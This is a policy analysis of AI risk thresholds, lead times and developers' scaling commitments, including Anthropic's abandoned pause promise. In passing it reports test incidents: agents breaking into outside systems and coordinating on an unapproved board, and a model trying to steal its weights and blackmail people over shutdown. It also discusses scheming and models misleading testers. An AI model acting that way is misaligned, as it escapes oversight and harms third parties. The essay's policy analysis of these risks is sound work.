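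Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a ranking. Each year, regulators would score models on an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for the risks that concern them, and examine the top 5% to 10%. She also suggests comparing models only with others of a similar kind, so the most capable biological models would get attention even if they were far smaller than any leading chatbot. In a group the size of Epoch AI's database, regulators would examine about 60 to 120 models, a manageable number. But they would first need information about every model to rank them, and they would examine the same share each year however many were dangerous.

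Because data matters more than compute in biology, a rule for biological models should probably depend on a model's training data and purpose. For example, a government could require a short risk assessment for any model designed to predict the properties of pathogens, whatever its size. According to Epoch AI, the developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, have already removed certain viral sequences from the training data. Nobody yet knows how well this works, because a model might learn some of the same things from related organisms.

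#### Designating models one at a time

The European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP could extend to distilled models. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act also covers models with high-impact capabilities according to suitable tests, so a distilled model below the threshold may still be covered. The Commission adds in its published FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. Training compute does not capture either well.

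As of early December 2026, the Commission appeared not to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP based on its capabilities. *Article 52*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not seem to have published one.

The power is still new in practice. The Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel that can alert it to a dangerous model only this year, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), published in June. An alert needs at least a simple majority, under the rules published on EUR-Lex. The panel first met in person on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), had already brought experts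 together to develop methods for deciding when a model poses systemic risk.

Designation should work best for open-weight language models, because scientists can download and test them without the developer's permission. A small model that a company keeps private is much harder to notice. Designating quickly also matters more for open-weight models, since designation cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

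The gap is larger for biological models, because the Commission can designate only *general-purpose* AI models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the Commission's AI Office looks for more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. xTrimoPGLM-100B and Evo 2 were trained with enough compute, but they work with proteins and DNA, so the Commission probably could not designate either of them, even if tests showed that it was dangerous. To cover such models, EU legislators would have to widen the definition or write a separate rule for biological tools.

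## Will the trigger fire in time when capabilities grow fast?

An accurate test is useless if it shows that a model is dangerous too late for anyone to respond. Testing and building safeguards take time, and developers keep improving their models in the meantime. The trigger therefore has to be set below the dangerous level, and the faster models are improving, the further below it has to be.

### How early is early enough?

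Let *D* be the level at which a model becomes dangerous without safeguards, and *T* the level at which the trigger fires. Capabilities grow at a rate *g*. It takes a time *M* to find out that a model has reached *T*, including the wait for the next scheduled test, and a further time *S* to put safeguards in place. The safeguards will be ready in time if:

*T* ≤ *D* − *g*(*M* + *S*) − *m*

The last term, *m*, is a margin for errors in the test and sudden jumps in capability.

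The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, can be used to estimate how early the trigger must fire. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, if testing takes two months and safeguards take four, models gain about 7 points before the safeguards are ready, so the trigger must fire at least that far below the dangerous level. The table shows the required gap for other delays and growth rates, without any added safety margin.

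| Time for testing and safeguards | 8 points a year (before April 2024) | 14 points a year (since September 2024) | 28 points a year (if the pace doubled again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 6 months | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 year | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| 3 years | 24 | 42 | 84 |

The growth rate can change without much warning. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the pace had nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. A company that had used the old rate to set a six-month buffer would have made it 4 points wide, and at the new rate models would have gained those 4 points in just over three months.

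Individual models can also jump ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, and its 90% prediction interval for a new leading model runs from about 164 to 174. A margin of 6 points would therefore cover all but about one in twenty new leading models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, scored 174, at the top of the interval. The previous record was 169, so a single release raised the record by 5 points, more than four months of average growth. Adding the 6-point margin increases the six-month buffer from 7 points to 13.

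The index does not measure danger, and nobody knows which score, if any, would indicate that a model is dangerous. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they answer questions about viruses. A developer would have to repeat the calculation with a test of the specific ability it is worried about and the growth rate for that ability.

Some abilities grow by doubling, so the buffer between the trigger and the dangerous level has to be a ratio. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. Suppose a model became dangerous once it could do tasks that take a person 40 hours. Over a six-month delay, task length would grow 2.8-fold, so the trigger would have to fire at about 14 hours. At the slower pace, it could have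 fired at about 22 hours.

Testers also need a test that still works at these levels. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A 14-hour trigger would be just inside that limit. If a model exceeded the limit, nobody could tell whether it could work for 20 hours or 40.

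A wide buffer causes false positives. At 14 points a year, a 13-point buffer would start a restriction about 11 months before the danger arrived, holding back models that were not yet dangerous. A better first trigger would require only that the developer prepare. Preparation does far less harm if the alarm was premature, and it shortens *S*, so the trigger that restricts a model can be set closer to the dangerous level.

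### Buffers that companies have tried

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required full tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of improvements to a trained model. It also called for a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Whether a sixfold buffer was enough depends on how fast effective compute grows. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the buffer lasts about eight months. If a model enters the buffer just after a test and the next test comes three months later, the company has about five months left to install safeguards, or about two months if the next test comes after six.

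When Anthropic moved to six-month intervals in October 2024, it also dropped the sixfold figure, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needed. Its staff would instead estimate informally how further scaling and research might change the test results. The admission was fair, but outsiders can criticize a number that is too small more easily than an informal estimate they never see.

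Google DeepMind set an alert below its critical capability level for cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed this alert in March 2025. Google did not think the model had reached the critical level, but it thought a revision might within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place. The lead-time condition calls for this kind of first trigger, which starts preparation without holding the model back.

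Newman and colleagues object that Google alone chose the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided how to respond. They want independent bodies to take part in all three decisions, and thresholds with adequate safety margins. They also cite an experiment in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of exploiting software flaws. A margin therefore has to allow not only for better models but also for better ways of using a model, which people can discover after testing ends.

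#### Component abilities as warning signs

Testers could also look for the parts of a dangerous ability before the whole appears. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, develops this idea, which he and Charlotte Stix proposed in 2024. They call the parts precursory capabilities, meaning skills a model needs to perform the dangerous task. For an attack on a hardened computer system, these might include reading unfamiliar code, spotting a flaw in it, turning the flaw into a working attack and staying on task for hours. Pistillo would order these skills from less to more dangerous and use the later ones as a warning line just before the final one.

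Testing each step of an attack separately could give earlier warning than testing only the complete attack. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model must succeed at all of them, each independently of the others. If it succeeds at each step half the time, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. If its success rate at each step rises to 80%, the attack works about 33% of the time. Testers who measured only complete attacks would see almost no success and then a sudden jump, missing the steady progress on the individual steps.

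The method is better at ruling danger out than at predicting when it will arrive. A model that lacks a skill on the list can't perform the task, provided the task really requires that skill. A model with every skill on the list might still be either a month or two years from combining them. Each list also takes time to write. Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on the lists, but he notes that OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and that testers were examining o1 for it about a year later. He suggests that AI companies begin the work through the Frontier Model Forum, which would probably be quicker than waiting for an international standard.

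### Evidence that arrives too late

Some of the best tests are also the slowest, and newer models may be released before the results are, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, tested leading models from mid-2025. In June 2025, the highest score on Epoch AI's index was 147.5, for OpenAI's o3-pro. By February 2026, when Anthropic described the problem, GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 156.2, almost 9 points higher.

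Such a trial goes out of date faster if it finds no danger, so slow trials are more useful for confirming a danger than for lifting a restriction. If an old model gave novices dangerous help, a newer one probably does too, and the finding is still a good reason to act. But if the old model gave no help, that is weak evidence about its successor.

Researchers could also run a slow trial and quick tests on the same models to learn which quick scores go with real help in the laboratory. They could then apply the quick tests to each new model. This works only while the quick tests still distinguish between models, and Anthropic's models already pass most of its quick biology tests.

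Official assessments have similar trouble keeping up. The *International AI Safety Report*, which summarizes the evidence for policymakers, first appeared in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they published an early update because one report a year could not capture the pace of change. A government relying on a yearly assessment would be using evidence 14 index points out of date just before each new edition.

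#### Break-ins during testing

A model can cause harm before its developer has decided whether to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating their cybersecurity skills. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic later disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

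A trigger tied to either release or the test result would have been too late for all of these break-ins. Running the test was the dangerous activity, so the safeguards had to be ready before there was evidence that they were necessary.

Developers can deal with this by choosing an earlier signal. They could use the previous model's results, plus the largest plausible jump in capability, to decide how strictly to isolate a new model. They could also start by testing component skills on a machine with no network connection, and move to realistic attacks only after checking the isolation. Both measures would slow testing and so lengthen *M*, but an evaluation that can damage other people's systems needs its own safeguards.

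#### Safeguards that take years

Security against the most capable attackers takes far longer to build than any test takes to run. RAND, a research institute, has defined security levels for protecting model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. According to Anthropic, RAND considers this level "currently not possible" and expects developers to need help from the national security community to reach it.

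If building such protection takes three years, the lead-time condition requires a buffer of 42 points at the current growth rate. The best score has risen by only about 37 points since September 2024, so a trigger 42 points below today's best model would have to fire on a model weaker than OpenAI's o1-mini. Few people would have accepted a test of that model as proof that the world needed SL5. Capability triggers are a poor way to start projects this long. Companies and governments have to start them based on forecasts and accept that some of the work may prove unnecessary.

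The time available also depends on competitors. In April 2026 OpenAI offered the public a version of GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still withholding its Mythos model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that GPT-5.5 appeared nearly as capable as Mythos at cyberattacks. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block the most dangerous uses. If those safeguards failed, a hospital had only until OpenAI's release to repair its systems, however long Anthropic withheld Mythos.

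DeepSeek released V4 the same week and said it was three to six months behind the leaders. The gap looks larger on Epoch AI's index, where V4 scored 149. GPT-5 was the first model to pass that score, more than eight months earlier. Either gap is much shorter than the time needed for the slowest safeguards.

### When AI speeds up AI research

So far the growth rate *g* has not depended on the threshold. AI that can automate AI research is the hardest case because crossing the threshold could itself raise *g*. Such a system would help build its successor, which might be even better at research.

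Suppose progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year when a model crosses the threshold. A 7-point buffer that should have lasted six months then lasts three. If the pace doubles again after every 7 points, models gain 21 points in a little over five months, compared with 18 months at the original rate. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because experiments need chips and electricity, and a shortage of either could slow progress.

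Automation could also speed up work on safety. If AI doubles the pace of progress but also halves the time needed to test models and build safeguards, the required buffer stays the same. Halving that time seems plausible for software safeguards, such as classifiers, but much less plausible for running an eight-week laboratory trial with human participants, building a secure data center or passing an act of Congress. These slower steps would take up a growing share of the lead time.

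#### Defining and measuring the threshold

Anthropic's threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. For now, the company tests models only for their ability to do AI research. It will treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements might also make sense.

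Applying this definition requires measuring how much progress has sped up and determining how much of the change is due to the model. Epoch AI estimates that progress since 2024 has been almost twice as fast as in the previous two years or so, but associates the change with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. To say that a model has doubled the pace, Anthropic must estimate how fast its researchers would have worked without it, which nobody can observe directly.

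In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, though probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to the company's products. The Next Web describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In September, using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. When a measure changes this much in six months, there is little time between a reassuring result and an alarming one.

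By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It did find that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

Google's two findings are consistent because the parts of the work that AI does not speed up limit overall speed. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 50 + 5 = 55, so the team is only about 1.8 times as fast. It would still be below a twofold threshold with nearly all of its coding automated. If AI then made the other half three times faster, the total would fall to about 22 days, and the team would be 4.6 times as fast as it was originally. A developer that measures only overall speed could therefore go from below the threshold to far above it with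 one improvement. Measuring each part separately, as Pistillo recommends for other abilities, would give more warning.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report unless the help was real but too limited in scope to speed up the whole process, or the situation changed within weeks. An interview about faster releases is weaker evidence than a safety assessment. Still, a regulator judging whether the threshold was close would have received two very different impressions from the company in under two months.

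#### Acting before anyone can see the line

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should not wait for a clear signal, because they may be unable to tell when they are passing the point after which they can no longer restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international halt to advanced AI development.

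His argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors could find, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no country could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. If the model can do AI research, whoever has a copy can use it to find more efficient training methods, even if a treaty restricts what human researchers may do. Such a model would also be less obviously dangerous than one that can design weapons, so companies would be under more pressure to build it.

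Better methods could also weaken a compute limit much faster than in the earlier example, which assumed that efficiency triples each year. Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the high end, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in less than seven months.

I find this convincing as an argument for preparing early, but less so for stopping early. Barnett counts even a harmless model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to help build a harmful one. That definition might cover many useful models, and banning them all would also do harm. But he also recommends measures that would let governments restrain AI later and impose relatively little burden today. Governments could track chips, for example, before anyone agrees on where the line is. They could then impose restrictions faster, which would make a late trigger less disastrous.

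Some company leaders accept part of this reasoning. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are among the supporters of a statement, reproduced by Clark, warning that automated research could accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The statement also says that society may need the option to gain time, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its unilateral commitment to pause.

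### Have developers already passed the lines that should have stopped them?

Some advocates of a pause think the trigger has already fired. They propose *retroactive* if-then commitments, in which developers act as if they had made their promises several years ago. A cautious person in 2020 might have promised to pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developer's goals. Models have since done such things in tests, or come close. These advocates argue that developers should therefore stop until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They would count the ambiguous cases too, since the purpose of precaution is to act when a system looks potentially dangerous.

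Newman and colleagues use Claude Opus 4 as an example. They quote Anthropic's report that, in tests, the model sometimes tried to steal its own weights or blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Anthropic did not consider this a major new risk and released the model, with stricter safeguards that it applied because of the risk from biological weapons.

The usual reply is that the old thresholds were badly chosen, because people in 2020 had never seen these systems and guessed at which behaviors would accompany real danger. In one documented case, the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy would have required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further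 testing and faster preparation, and added a new threshold for AI research.

Retroactive commitments also have a selection problem. Nobody made most of these commitments at the time, so a critic can look at what models do today and imagine that a sensible person would have drawn the line there. Predictions published at the time would be better evidence.

But the absence of a catastrophe is not enough to support the reply, because a trigger with a proper buffer is supposed to fire before any harm occurs. If a model crosses a line and nothing bad happens for a year, the line may have been wrong, or the year may have been the lead time it was meant to provide. The old worry still seems sound for deception. Every threshold in this approach depends on tests, and test results are less reliable when a model can mislead its testers. That calls for at least a larger margin, even if it does not justify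 a general pause.

Developers could make such disputes easier to settle by writing down, next to each threshold, which harm it is meant to precede and roughly how long they expect the gap to be. If that time passed without the harm becoming any more likely, they would have a good reason to raise the threshold. If they wanted to raise it sooner, they would have to explain what they had learned.

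## Do developers impose the promised restrictions once a threshold is crossed?

So far, developers have mostly imposed the restrictions they promised when those restrictions were fairly light. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent and held Astra back for a few weeks. The most demanding promise, to stop development if safeguards fall behind, has a worse record. Anthropic made it in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, without ever having paused because of it.

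### What the companies promise

All twelve policies that METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include safeguards on how people can use a model, and eleven include measures to protect the weights from theft. Nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six companies give both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Cohere gives neither.

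Eleven of the policies cover chemical or biological weapons in some form. Only six cover AI that automates AI research.

The comparison predates Anthropic's change of policy. The table shows Anthropic's current policy beside the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI has since been rewriting its framework.

| Company | Dangers with thresholds | Promised response | Promise to stop? |
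|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Existing safeguards or better for weapons; monitoring, security research and public reports for the rest | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level | Yes, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
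| Google DeepMind (2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Security and deployment safeguards | Yes, for both deployment and development |

### The promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

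Safety researchers disagreed from the start about the value of responsible scaling policies (RSPs). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended them in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that a useful pause needs stated conditions for starting and ending, which general calls to stop AI development usually lacked. In his view, scaling policies supplied both, and governments could later turn them into law.

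Simeon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He pointed out that risk managers in established industries decide how much risk is acceptable, estimate the likelihood and severity of each danger, and then show that their safeguards keep the total below the limit. He argued that Anthropic had skipped most of these steps and used vague terms that it could interpret for itself. He also thought the name "responsible scaling" gave people the false impression that companies had the risks under control.

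Campos was right that vague thresholds would cause trouble, as Anthropic's later difficulty with its biology tests showed. But a precise limit on risk would not have made a developer keep its promise while rivals went ahead.

The promise also had an exception for that situation, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and urge the US government to regulate.

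Few people seem to have given the exception much weight. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an online exchange in which a critic complained that Anthropic had never made clear when it would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", and he thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would eventually force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, set up a prediction market on whether this would happen, and by April 2026 its estimate was near zero.

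### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no general promise to pause. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in use and separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it once planned to protect the weights of more dangerous models against theft by governments. It now recommends that protection for the industry but does not commit to providing it alone.

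In return, Anthropic promised more information. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports also cover some models that only its own staff use, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If that explanation depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report.

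Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while competitors trained powerful models without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The company also cited slow government action and the difficulty of meeting its highest safety levels on its own. It considered defining those levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

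In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. That is a permission rather than a promise. The promises to delay that survive apply in two situations, both involving AI able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
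- **All its competitors are careful.** If every developer with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match their protections and delay until it does.

Neither promise applies when several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic fears and probably the most likely one.

### Honest retreat or broken promise?

Williams and Freund, writing on the website of the research organization GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and perhaps pushed governments to act, whereas a report admitting the risk is too high probably won't. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering as much information in return.

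Williams and Freund had never thought a pause very likely. If Anthropic had retained the promise and used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer an open admission. They also value the new reports, although Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact.

Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change in advance was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but he still counts it as a broken promise because people had relied on it. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One employee, Drake Thomas, considers version 3.0 an improvement but accepts that he and others had made the old commitments sound more ironclad than they were. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied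 that it was making a U-turn.

Even if Anthropic was right to abandon the promise, it may have been wrong to let people depend on it. The harm falls partly on other developers, because an if-then commitment reassures rivals and governments only if they expect the developer to keep it.

### Promises get more expensive as they come due

A developer usually promises restrictions years before they cost it anything. Suppose a pause would cost a company $2 billion, and in 2023 the company sees a 10% chance of ever having to pause. The promise then has an expected cost of $200 million. If it brings $300 million worth of goodwill, new recruits and relief from political pressure, the company gains by making it.

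By the time the threshold is crossed, the company has already received those benefits, and pausing would cost it the full $2 billion. Even if the company was sincere in 2023, it will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more than that, or if its leaders care about more than money.

Several of Anthropic's revisions fit this pattern:

- In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to stop.
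- Its old policy required a detailed safety argument once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and subjective. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.
- On July 8, 2026, it narrowed its remaining threshold for automated research. AI that merely prevents progress from slowing no longer counts, even if progress would be far slower without it.

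Each change had a defensible reason. The insider exemption, for instance, rested on the view that attackers were more likely to jailbreak a model than to steal it. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had not declared the threshold crossed. But the company was rewriting its requirements just as they were about to apply, when it had the strongest incentive to conclude that they were badly designed.

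### The incentive not to declare

A developer can also avoid a burdensome restriction by deciding that its model is still below the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as another reason for rewriting its policy. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to declare a high threshold crossed, because doing so could have led to very burdensome safeguards or even a pause.

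When test results are ambiguous, developers can easily avoid declaring a threshold crossed without being dishonest. If the evidence is evenly split, a team whose product launch depends on the answer may sincerely find the reassuring half more convincing. Harsher restrictions increase the temptation, so a strict policy can produce fewer declarations than a mild one.

Events in November 2026 support this theory. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated research. That threshold requires the pace of progress to double. At the doubled pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold, which is as much as it normally grows in two years.

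Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Declaring early makes sense because evidence of faster progress arrives only after the progress has happened.

Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted risk report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

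Anthropic may have found it easier to declare the threshold crossed because doing so had few consequences. The policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development, tests of Claude's behavior, and internal testers who are better at finding jailbreaks than the outside testers Anthropic pays. None of these measures requires Anthropic to delay or withhold a model. Some of this work was already under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had completed a version of the jailbreak goal, for biological weapons safeguards, on October 6, almost three months early.

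Another explanation is investor protection, since a company about to sell shares can get into legal trouble for hiding a risk. Zinner found no announcement of the decision outside the securities filing. The decision also left a gap in the requirement for outside review. Anthropic must get outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold, but the company has now met the threshold without naming a model that has.

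### The pause that nobody had required

Less than three weeks later, Anthropic held back anyway. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the company delayed training by six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers. It was also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones.

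Anthropic's decision to delay training its latest model over safety concerns is good evidence that it will sometimes accept a costly delay even with the promise gone. It is also evidence that Anthropic can afford a short delay, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though other news may have contributed to the rise.

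But the company chose the delay and can end it under conditions it sets itself. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if he was not satisfied with progress by January. He did not define satisfactory progress, so nobody outside the company can check whether that condition has been met.

### When rivals do not stop

Competition makes a unilateral pause harder to sustain. For example, two developers, A and B, might each have to choose between releasing a new model now and waiting for better safeguards. The market is worth 10, and they split it equally if they make the same choice. If only one releases, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each release without the safeguards also costs A and B 2 each in expected losses, because a disaster would bring lawsuits and harsh regulation for the whole industry.

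| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A releases** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by releasing, whether B waits (7 instead of 5) or releases (1 instead of −1). B faces the same choice, so both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 5 if both had waited. The table leaves out the losses of everyone else, who would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

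It therefore explains why a developer might not pause but does not justify the decision. A's pause removes the danger from A's own model even if B releases its model. To justify not pausing, Anthropic must also claim that the world would be less safe if it fell behind.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends this claim by describing a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic leads the industry, and that leading also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that spreading Anthropic's practices doesn't justify the race toward more powerful AI if its standards are inadequate, as he thinks they are.

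The race to the top has had some success, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. But their promises also depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is less specific. It treats its measures as recommendations for the industry, and whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do.

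OpenAI's conditions are better because they set a minimum and make any retreat public. But if every careful developer is only slightly more careful than the least careful one, the least careful developer largely determines how safe the industry is.

### What could make the promises hold?

A law can change the payoffs by fining developers that release without safeguards. In the example, a fine of more than 2 would make waiting the better choice for each developer, whatever the other did. The fine has to exceed what a company gains by going first, and California's maximum of $1 million does not.

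The state laws that hold large developers to their own published frameworks make it harder for developers to break their promises, but they also make promising riskier. Anthropic keeps separate documents for its legal duties, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A company that expects a court to enforce its framework has good reason to leave its ambitious goals out of it. Such laws therefore need to set minimum commitments, so that developers can't comply by promising very little.

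Williams and Freund argued that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay partly does this. He calls for the power to block models that lack matching safeguards, mandatory risk assessments and testing, and limits on how fast AI may improve AI. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, a stronger position than the one in the draft bill Anthropic had circulated.

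Outside evaluators are a better remedy for the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because they do not lose sales when a model crosses it. METR's calculation of 1.97 gave the public a much clearer idea of how close Anthropic was to the threshold than the company's "less than a factor of 2". But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also could not declare the threshold crossed on Anthropic's behalf. A stronger arrangement would treat a disputed threshold as crossed unless the evaluator agreed it had not been.

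Commitments that depend on others can work without a law if each developer can see what the others are doing. Suppose both developers in the example promise to wait as long as the other does. A developer that cheats gets 7 until its rival notices and releases too, and 1 after that. If the rival releases after a fraction *s* of the period, the cheater averages 7*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 6*s*. When *s* is below two thirds, this is less than the 5 it would get by waiting. In a six-month contest, the rival would have to notice and respond within four months.

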